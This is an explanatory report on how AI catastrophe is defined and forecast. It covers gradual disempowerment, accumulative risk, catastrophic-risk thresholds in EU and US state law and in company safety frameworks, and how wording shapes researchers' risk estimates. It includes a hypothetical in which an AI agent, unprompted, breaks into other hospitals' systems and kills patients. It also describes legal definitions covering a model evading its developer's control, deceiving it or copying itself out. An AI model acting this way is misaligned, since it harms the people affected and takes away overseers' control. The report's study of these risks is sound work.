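The table gives an invented example of how people could gain at first and still lose influence over the government. The country taxes wages at 30 per cent and income from capital, such as profits and rents, at 20 per cent. AI raises output but lowers the share that goes to workers.

| | Before AI | AI does much of the work | AI does nearly all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
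| National output | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Wages | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 120 | 380 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 24 | 6 |
| Tax from capital | 8 | 24 | 76 |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | 69% | 50% | 7% |

In the middle column, wages are a third higher than before, so most workers would probably welcome the change. But the government already collects as much tax from capital as from wages. In the last column, wages have fallen to a third of their original level, while the government's revenue has more than tripled, from 26 to 82. Losing all tax from wages would have taken away most of the government's income before AI, but would now make little difference to it.

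### What economists expect of wages

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes a similar rise and fall, in which AI might first raise wages by making workers more productive and later lower them as more people compete for the remaining jobs. According to its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some economists expect only modest effects on total employment, while others argue that if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks, it could reduce wages and employment significantly. The two groups disagree mainly about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether enough new kinds of work will appear.

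People could keep their jobs even if AI were better than them at everything. Computing power is limited, and its owners will use it where it earns the most, which may leave other tasks to people. Economists call this comparative advantage. It can preserve jobs, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. If AI can do an hour of bookkeeping with 50 cents' worth of computing, an employer has no reason to pay a bookkeeper more than 50 cents for the same work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive, while the gains go mainly to the owners of capital. Some work would still pay if customers preferred a person, or if society wanted one for ethical reasons or to keep control. For example, people may insist on a human judge even when a machine's rulings are better.

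The evidence on jobs so far is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies from Denmark and the United States that find no link between AI and total employment. Other research finds that in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment has fallen among young Americans but held steady or risen among older workers. Four months after ChatGPT appeared, writing jobs on one freelance platform had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent. Demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24 per cent. All these studies concern systems that still needed substantial human help, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if AI surpassed people at nearly everything.

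### Passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "passive" loss of control to mean that people adopt AI so widely, and rely on it so much for decisions and other important functions, that they undermine their own control. In an active loss of control, the AI system itself acts to undermine oversight. The report's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind, and part of the passive kind is covered in a chapter on human autonomy, so someone who read only the first chapter could easily conclude that the danger begins when an AI system resists oversight.

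There is some evidence of over-reliance on AI. Three months after clinicians in one study began using AI, they were about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without it. In another experiment, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards those it suggested. Both effects are limited, and neither study shows that anyone lost control of an institution.

People who rely on a machine keep control as long as they can take the work back. A hospital that lets AI read its scans can still do without it while enough of its doctors know how to read them. Once those doctors have retired, switching the system off would mean giving up diagnosis from scans. For a situation to count as loss of control, Bengio and colleagues require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A country whose hospitals, banks and ministries all depended on AI in this way would meet that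 requirement, even if every system obeyed orders.

People might also hand over decisions on purpose. In November 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Amodei denied wanting people to "surrender human free will" and said that democratic processes must govern AI, according to *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as rejecting any "handover" of society to AI. A parliament that openly delegates a decision keeps its power as long as it can take the decision back. Delegation becomes a problem if the parliament can't reverse it, and by then it may matter little whether anyone chose the arrangement.

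### Votes and property

People without jobs would still have votes, and many would own some assets. In the last column of the table, the government could restore workers' original after-tax income of 42 by paying them 28, about a third of its revenue. It would still have twice as much left to spend as before AI. Voters would surely demand at least this. If workers owned a quarter of the country's capital, they would need no help, because it would bring them 95 a year before tax. Pensioners already have a great deal of political influence, though they do little paid work.

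Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution could keep people comfortable but argue that it only moves the problem from the economy to the state. In the example, workers would receive two thirds of their income from a government that gets almost nothing from them. They would lose the leverage they had before AI, when they could withhold work or taxes, and the government could put pressure on them by withholding payments.

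Votes and property rights also depend on people to enforce them. Pensioners' votes count because officials and soldiers respect election results, and most of them have parents and expect to grow old. A property title is worth something only as long as a court will uphold it. Ball similarly writes that people can be on their way to disempowerment while still electing their representatives.

This reply is strong but incomplete. Norway has lived partly on oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, so a government with plenty of other income doesn't always turn away from its citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers. Its example suggests that good institutions can survive when a government stops depending on its citizens in one way, but nobody knows whether they could survive if it stopped depending on them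 altogether. Owning capital is also an incomplete protection. If workers owned 5 per cent of the capital instead of a quarter, it would bring them only 19, and they could most easily obtain a larger share while employers still needed them.

### Resistance and adaptation

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that accounts like these portray people as too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh consider feedback that makes matters worse but neglect feedback that slows or reverses the decline. New technology has often provoked revolts. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

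Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths at different speeds, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that is "global and permanent". The European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and social security, while the Communist Party of China can restrict a technology it considers a threat. He foresees conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has displaced. He thinks the mere expectation of superintelligence could upset society before the machine exists, and he calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

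Jedlička is right that a smooth and uniform decline is unlikely. But resistance also has to succeed, and he concedes that the direct effect of the English revolts was often short-lived. American screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023 by going on strike, which worked because the studios needed them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose that kind of leverage. They also expect AI to help governments predict and suppress protests, though Jedlička thinks they give the possibility of conflict too little attention.

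A country that protects its workers gives others an example to follow, but it may come under pressure to copy rivals that automate their armies and industries. Kulveit and colleagues think people might see the problem and still fail to stop it, mainly because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. Companies that grow rich by replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking people's influence, for instance by measuring AI's share of the economy and of major company decisions, but they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. Jedlička's objection therefore gives reason to think gradual disempowerment is less likely, particularly where people organise early, but it gives little reassurance about what happens if they organise late.

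### Decisive and accumulative risk

In gradual disempowerment, institutions may run very well but stop serving people. Kasirzadeh instead describes a future in which institutions break down. She contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up over time, "gradually weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

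Kasirzadeh attributes the decisive view to Ord, who wrote that by a catastrophe he meant "a single decisive event", not a combination of events that is bad overall. She also thinks this view explains why many people separate existential risks from social ones. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, said in 2023 that his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not regard as existentially serious. If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the harms that worry Gebru could be early stages of what worries Hinton. She compares such harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which matter little individually but together change the climate.

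Her example scenario is set in 2040, and she calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to design dangerous pathogens. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. The richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

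Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Because people no longer know which information to trust, governments can't restore order or agree on a joint response. Faults in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications make everything worse. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

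None of this requires a superintelligence, and human criminals with good tools could carry out several parts of it. The scenario therefore belongs mostly to the broad use of "AI risk". The main exception is the job losses, which would reach that scale only after AI had replaced people in a great deal of work, including maintaining the AI itself.

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis and gradual disempowerment are easy to confuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* confuses them under the heading of gradual loss of control. It defines the risk in Kasirzadeh's terms, as small disruptions that lead to a sudden catastrophe, but illustrates it with the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, in which AI displaces workers until they can't afford basic necessities. The two risks have different warning signs. Blackouts, bank failures and public distrust would suggest that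 Kasirzadeh's process was under way, while gradual disempowerment could advance during an economic boom, with reliable electricity and excellent public services.

### Whether small harms add up

Societies repair damage as well as suffer it, so a long list of harms need not end in collapse. A simple model shows what the disagreement is about:

$$D_{t+1} = (1-r)\,D_t + d$$

- *D* with the subscript *t* is the damage that society carries in year *t*.
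- *d* is the new damage that AI causes each year.
- *r* is the fraction of existing damage that society repairs each year.

If AI adds *d* units of damage a year and society repairs a fraction *r* of the accumulated damage each year, the total levels off at *d*/*r*. With 5 units added and 20 per cent repaired, the damage never exceeds 25. If collapse becomes possible only at 60, these harms never add up to a catastrophe. But if the repair rate falls to 5 per cent, the damage rises towards 100, and a society that starts at 25 passes 60 in the thirteenth year, although AI does no more harm each year than before.

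The accumulative hypothesis depends less on the number of harms than on whether they weaken society's ability to repair them. Kasirzadeh argues that they might, because manipulation and surveillance weaken the trust that governments need in an emergency. Jedlička's complaint about missing feedback applies more strongly here than to gradual disempowerment, since a series of visible failures gives people many chances to respond. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes partial recoveries, but she assumes that the overall trend is downwards and doesn't estimate how fast societies recover.

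She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that damage spreads quickly, but it does little to show that the damage would be permanent, because the world economy recovered and the same connections helped distribute vaccines.

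Another objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real and that a simpler model would overlook it. This is a fair reason to study the problem, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict the collapse. The scenario's ending also blurs her distinction, because a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids would be a decisive event in almost any society. Ord could accept most of the scenario by treating the earlier harms as conditions that make an existential catastrophe more likely.

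The distinction still matters for prevention. Kasirzadeh recommends central, international control of the most advanced AI to prevent decisive risks, similar to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. The network would have to start early, because in her scenario people stop trusting official information before the blackouts begin.

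## Definitions in law and in company safety policies

A public body that monitors AI, such as the ones Kasirzadeh proposes, needs a rule for deciding which systems to watch and which incidents to investigate. "More capable than people" would be hard to apply, since even a closely studied model like GPT-6 Astra meets some versions of that standard and fails others. Lawmakers and AI companies use measures that are easier to check: how much computing went into a model, whether it has a particular ability, or how many people it could hurt.

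### Computing power

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Article 3* of the Act defines this as a risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities" and has a significant impact on the European market, either because the models reach so many people or because they affect things like health, security and fundamental rights. The risk must also be able to spread at scale, for instance through products that other firms build on the model.

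High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This definition compares models only with each other. The best model would have high-impact capabilities even if it were worse than a schoolchild at everything. If the leading models far surpassed people, a model slightly behind them could also surpass people but fall outside the definition.

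In practice, the laws rely largely on how much computation went into training a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations. The Commission can also add a model that used less, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. California, New York and Illinois apply their laws to "frontier models", whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. On 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, training passes the European threshold after about 28 hours and the American one after about eleven and a half days.

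A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and an inspector can check it without defining intelligence. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given ability every year, then after four years a model as good as one that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 6 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds. The thresholds also leave out the computing a model uses when it runs, even though the way people run a model can greatly change its performance, as Astra's two scores on the same games showed.

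Lawmakers expected that these definitions might need updating. According to Recital 111 in the preamble to the EU AI Act, regulators should adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplement it with tests of capability. The threshold was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations in the consolidated text of July 2026. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definition. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this.

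### The European list of risks

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, sets out how companies that sign it will meet their duties under the Act. They must always consider four systemic risks: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; loss of control, as quoted earlier; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

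Two of the four, weapons and cyberattacks, include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Applying this means comparing what the same attacker could do with and without the model, so it doesn't require measuring the model against the best humans.

Companies must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on examples that include major accidents, concentration of power, damage to democratic processes and harm to non-human welfare. A European risk assessment could therefore cover a bloodless coup. The Code groups the possible sources of these risks into capabilities, propensities and "affordances" (such as access to tools and the number of users). This grouping is close to the three conditions for loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The fourteen capabilities include evading human oversight and automating AI research, and the propensities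 include "lawlessness" and colluding with other AI systems.

The thresholds are much lower once something has gone wrong. One death makes an event a "serious incident" under the Act. Signatories have ten days to report a death involving their model, but only five to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines make more sense as a way to warn others than as a ranking of severity, since an attacker who has broken into one network may be about to break into another.

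### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, counts casualties and money. The copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

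- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition's closest comparison with human ability is the term "expert-level," which requires a model only to match an expert. The definition excludes information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere and lawful activity of the federal government. The exclusion for federal activity would exempt some of the surveillance that worries writers on concentrated power, however many people it affected.

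The number 50 came out of negotiation. An analysis of an earlier draft by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives the threshold as more than 100 people, and a later analysis by the committee gives it as more than 50. New York made a similar change. Its RAISE Act originally referred to "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least a billion dollars in damage, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition almost word for word. Illinois's SB 315 does too, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier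 AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

None of the three laws forbids companies from building a model that poses a catastrophic risk. In each state, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess such risks, including the capability thresholds they use. Each company chooses its own thresholds. New York can fine a company for breaking its own framework, by up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would add a yearly audit from 2028 by a firm with no financial interest in the company. The auditor would check whether the company complied with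 the law, not whether its thresholds are adequate.

All three states also define a "critical safety incident", which companies must report. The term includes a loss of control that injures even one person. The figure of 50 therefore determines which dangers a company has to plan for, but companies must also report some incidents that harm far fewer people.

### Extinction in federal law

Since December 2022, when Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, U.S. law has defined existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This is much narrower than Bostrom's or Ord's definition, because it excludes a permanent dictatorship or a collapse that people survived. It sets no minimum probability, so a danger with a one in a trillion chance of killing everyone would qualify.

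The law separately defines a "global catastrophic risk" as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Its definition of "global catastrophic and existential threats" is looser than its definition of either kind of risk, because it includes any threat that may destroy critical infrastructure, even if the damage is not global. The examples include pandemics, asteroids and accidents with "emerging technologies", which presumably include AI.

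These definitions don't depend on what a machine can do, and the law places no duties on developers. It requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess the risks and report to Congress within a year, and every ten years after that. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried out an assessment for RAND. Ten years is a very long interval for AI, though it may suit asteroids and supervolcanoes.

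### What the companies measure

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This threshold is far higher than the one in California's SB 53. Even 2,000 casualties would be about 40 times the number in that law.

OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of ability, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI promises sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident, so these definitions may change.

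The self-improvement category still compares models with people. A model counts as High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It counts as Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

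Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, whose third version took effect in February 2026, also sets a threshold based on speed, a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. If both companies measured from the same starting pace, AI that tripled the speed of research would pass Anthropic's threshold but not reach OpenAI's Critical level. Both thresholds are well below the tenfold acceleration in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, which is sensible for a warning. However, the pace of progress is difficult to measure, and a company can be sure that a doubling is sustained only after it has lasted for some time, when the models responsible are already in use inside the company.

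Another of Anthropic's thresholds, CB-2, concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June 2026, the company concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, although without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That conclusion depends largely on how the company distinguishes significant help from help with something novel.

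The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels". A model reaches the level for cyberattacks when it helps attackers enough that people should expect additional harm on a "severe" scale. It reaches one of the levels for AI research when it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI algorithms, at about the same cost, even if it can't do anything else. This research level is a human baseline in the strict sense, and an unusually clear one, because it specifies the people, the task and the cost. It also compares the model with teams, as Genewein and colleagues do in their definition of superintelligence.

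### Why OpenAI classified Astra as Critical

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in this category if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

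Astra falls short of OpenAI's own definition of AGI, and far short of the system described in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. It reached OpenAI's highest danger level through its skill at hacking alone, and that level doesn't require a model to beat the best human hackers. Expert teams also find unknown flaws in well-defended systems, but such teams are few and need time, whereas anyone with enough computers can run many copies of a model.

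The classification supports Carlsmith's view that the abilities to worry about are those that bring power, regardless of a system's average ability. A law that applied only to AGI or superintelligence would not have covered Astra. However, the evidence is weaker because OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the assessment and announced the result. A company has commercial reasons to avoid the label, because it brings restrictions, and perhaps also some reason to want it, because it advertises a powerful product.

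OpenAI can still let people use a model it classifies as "Critical". It began releasing Astra two days later and, according to Axios, limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Whether that was safe depends on the safeguards, which the classification doesn't describe.

### One accident under twelve definitions

Suppose a hospital group leaves an AI agent running overnight to test its network for security flaws. Without being told to, the agent breaks into other hospitals' systems and disables their ward monitors. Thirty patients die and 25 suffer serious injuries. Damaged equipment and lost data cost $400 million, and the developer's shares lose $5 billion in value. In the morning, staff disconnect the agent. The developer earns $2 billion a year and trained the model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. For simplicity, assume every law applies, wherever the hospitals are.

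| Definition | What it depends on | Does the accident meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, "serious incident" | One death is enough | Yes |
| EU, "systemic risk" | Significant impact on the market, able to spread at scale | Probably |
| California, New York and Illinois, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people or a billion dollars, in one incident | Yes, if it was foreseeable |
| The same states, "critical safety incident" | An injury caused by loss of control is enough | Yes |
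| New York's original "critical harm" | At least 100 people or a billion dollars | No |
| United States, "global catastrophic risk" | Civilisation harmed or set back worldwide | No |
| United States, "existential risk" | Human extinction | No |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| OpenAI, "Critical" in cybersecurity | Ability to break into many well-defended critical systems unaided | Unclear |
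| Anthropic, pace of progress | A sustained doubling | No |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Novel chemical or biological weapons | No |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | Enough help to attackers for "severe" harm | Unclear |

The accident passes the states' threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries because the two are counted together, for a total of 55 people. With five fewer injuries, the total would be exactly 50, which is not enough. The financial loss would not meet the threshold for damage either, because New York's law excludes any loss in the value of shares, and the remaining 400 million dollars is too little. If the agent had attacked three hospitals in three separate incidents, possibly none of them would have passed.

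The developer might also argue that nobody could have foreseen the accident. That would have been easier before the Hugging Face incident.

The developer would have to report the accident in any case, because people died after a loss of control. New York allows 72 hours from the time the developer has good reason to believe the incident has occurred. California allows 15 days after the developer discovers it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

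It is unclear whether the accident meets two of the companies' definitions, because they concern what the model can do, and the accident shows only what it did. Hospitals often run old software. If the agent got in through a well-known flaw, the deaths are little evidence of its skill, since a much less capable model might have killed just as many people.

### The case for counting damage, and the case against

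Defining catastrophic risk by deaths and dollars of damage lets lawmakers avoid the disputes over AGI. Courts, insurers and the public already understand both measures, which work equally well however capable the system is. People who disagree about humanity's long-term potential can still agree that 50 deaths are a disaster. A threshold also keeps small faults, such as wrong answers and rude replies, out of the catastrophic risk plans that companies must write.

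These definitions are harder to apply before any deaths have occurred, because someone has to estimate how many there could be. Under the state laws, that is mainly the company that wants to sell the model. The word "material" also doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. A company could in good faith dismiss a one in a million chance of killing everyone as too remote to be material, yet spend a year on a one in ten chance of killing 60 people, even though the first risk has a far greater expected death toll.

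Counting damage also misses harm spread across many small incidents. A thousand frauds of two million dollars each cost two billion dollars in total, but none comes near the threshold. It could also miss gradual disempowerment, which might never involve an incident, and a coup with obedient machines, which could succeed without injuring anyone. The measure also has no levels above the threshold, so California classes both an accident that injures 51 people and human extinction as catastrophic risks.

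Near misses are perhaps the most serious gap. In the Hugging Face incident, nobody died and the known losses were small. Under the state definitions, such an event is a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The same conditions apply if a model copies itself out of its developer's computers without hurting anyone. The European Code is better because a signatory must report a serious cyberattack or such an escape within five days even if no one is hurt. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that companies use for research before putting them on the market. Most of the agents in July ran on a research model, so a lawyer could argue that the rules didn't cover it.

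On balance, damage thresholds are useful for defining which disasters a company must plan for but poor for deciding when it should act. Tests of a model's abilities are better for that decision because a company can run them while there is still time to add safeguards. The main fault of ability thresholds is that companies write them and judge the results themselves. The state laws combine the two approaches by defining the disaster and letting companies choose the warning signs. This would work better if someone outside the company also had to approve the warning signs.

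### A prospectus and a White House accord

Some official documents mention the danger without setting a threshold. Anthropic's prospectus of September 2026, a document describing the company to possible investors, lists existential risks to humanity. Prospectuses normally warn of lawsuits, competitors and the loss of key staff. Lawyers include such warnings partly so that investors can't complain later that the company hid something, and the warnings don't need to give a probability. The prospectus is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic's leaders think a catastrophe is. Investors care mainly about the value of their shares, and a fall in that value is the one kind of loss that New York's law doesn't cover. The warning does show that the company considers existential risk serious enough to raise with them.

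The Trump administration has adopted "super intelligence" as a name for AI. On 25 September 2026, it announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Four days later, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. The Associated Press and Forbes report that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

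No official definition of "super intelligence" seems to have come with the accord or followed it. That matters little while the accord is voluntary, since the companies know which of their products they have in mind. It would matter a great deal in a statute, because a court would have to choose a meaning. A company on trial would prefer "a system that outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts", since the law would then apply to nothing that exists today. If the term instead meant whatever the leading companies sell, the law would apply to an assistant that drafts emails.

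## How the wording changes estimates of the risk

Forecasts are hard to compare when the terms are vague. Someone who puts "AI risk" at 10 per cent may mean the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, that people ever lose power to it, or that something much milder happens. Survey researchers can test how much such differences matter by asking similar groups the same question in different words.

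### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about the future since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the project's October 2023 survey. The team invited about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI research venues, and 2,778 took part. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risks. On several topics, the team gave random groups different versions of a question.

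One version of the question concerned "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other concerned "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions cover what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and both exclude advantages that come simply from being human, such as when serving on a jury. Since occupations consist of tasks, a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation only by 2116.

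AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures for that round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI (every task) | Even chance of full automation (every occupation) | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
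| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Before the question about all occupations, participants gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well choose a later date. Only the HLMI question told participants to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which also favours an earlier date for HLMI.

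Even with the same definition, estimates depend on the form of the answer. Some participants gave the year by which HLMI would have a 50 per cent chance of arriving, while others gave the probability of HLMI at certain dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. HLMI was estimated to be 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

Estimates also depend on how far AI must surpass people. The median participant gave only a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after HLMI, and a 60 per cent chance after thirty years. Good and Bostrom feared machines that surpass people by a wide margin, so forecasts of HLMI don't cover them.

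### Four versions of the worst outcome

Each participant in 2023 also saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In a separate question, participants assumed that HLMI would exist and divided 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| Version | Median | Mean | Share who answered 10% or more |
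|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| HLMI has an "extremely bad" effect, "e.g. human extinction" | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The second version describes one way the first could come true, so it can't be more likely, but its median is twice as high. No participant contradicted themselves, because each saw only one of the three versions, but naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. The 100-year deadline had little effect. Either participants thought most of the danger lies in this century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

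The low mean in the last row is surprising because that question assumes HLMI exists, which should raise the estimated risk. People probably assign a lower probability to the worst outcome when they also have to assign probabilities to four others.

The choice between mean and median affects the reported estimate as much as any of these wordings. On the first question, the median answer is 5 per cent, but a minority of very high answers raises the mean to 16 per cent, so a journalist can truthfully report either figure.

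In the 2024 survey, the median for the first question rose from 5 to 10 per cent, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers, and in 2023 nearly half had already answered 10 per cent or more, so a few more such answers per hundred doubled the median. A headline saying that researchers' fears had doubled would exaggerate the change.

Nobody knows how much of these percentages refers to extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace says some evidence suggests the share is low, because participants' comments mention other outcomes and AI researchers often seem more worried about those. A report that researchers see "a 5 per cent chance of extinction" therefore misstates their answers.

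Grace also discusses a 2023 test in which another team gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the chance of extinction as "1 in X". These people's answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Grace replies that someone who really believes in a one in a million chance would enter 0 or 1 per cent, not 5, and that she knows of only one such result. Her reply is reasonable, but the test still suggests that some people have no settled number in mind until they are asked.

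### How much people disagree about the same words

Wording explains only part of the disagreement. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, looked at the 1,321 researchers who answered the first version in 2023. The middle 90 per cent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Some may have understood "severe disempowerment" differently, but that can hardly explain the whole range.

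Kauk then asked 241 language models the same question, word for word. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. This agreement is not independent evidence. Kauk thinks the models largely repeat what people have written, and 18 per cent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Someone who asks several chatbots about AI risk could easily conclude, wrongly, that experts agree on a figure of about 10 per cent.

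### When AGI arrives, by three definitions

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers given in April and May 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. The panel used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires a system on the market to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much as the people it outperforms.

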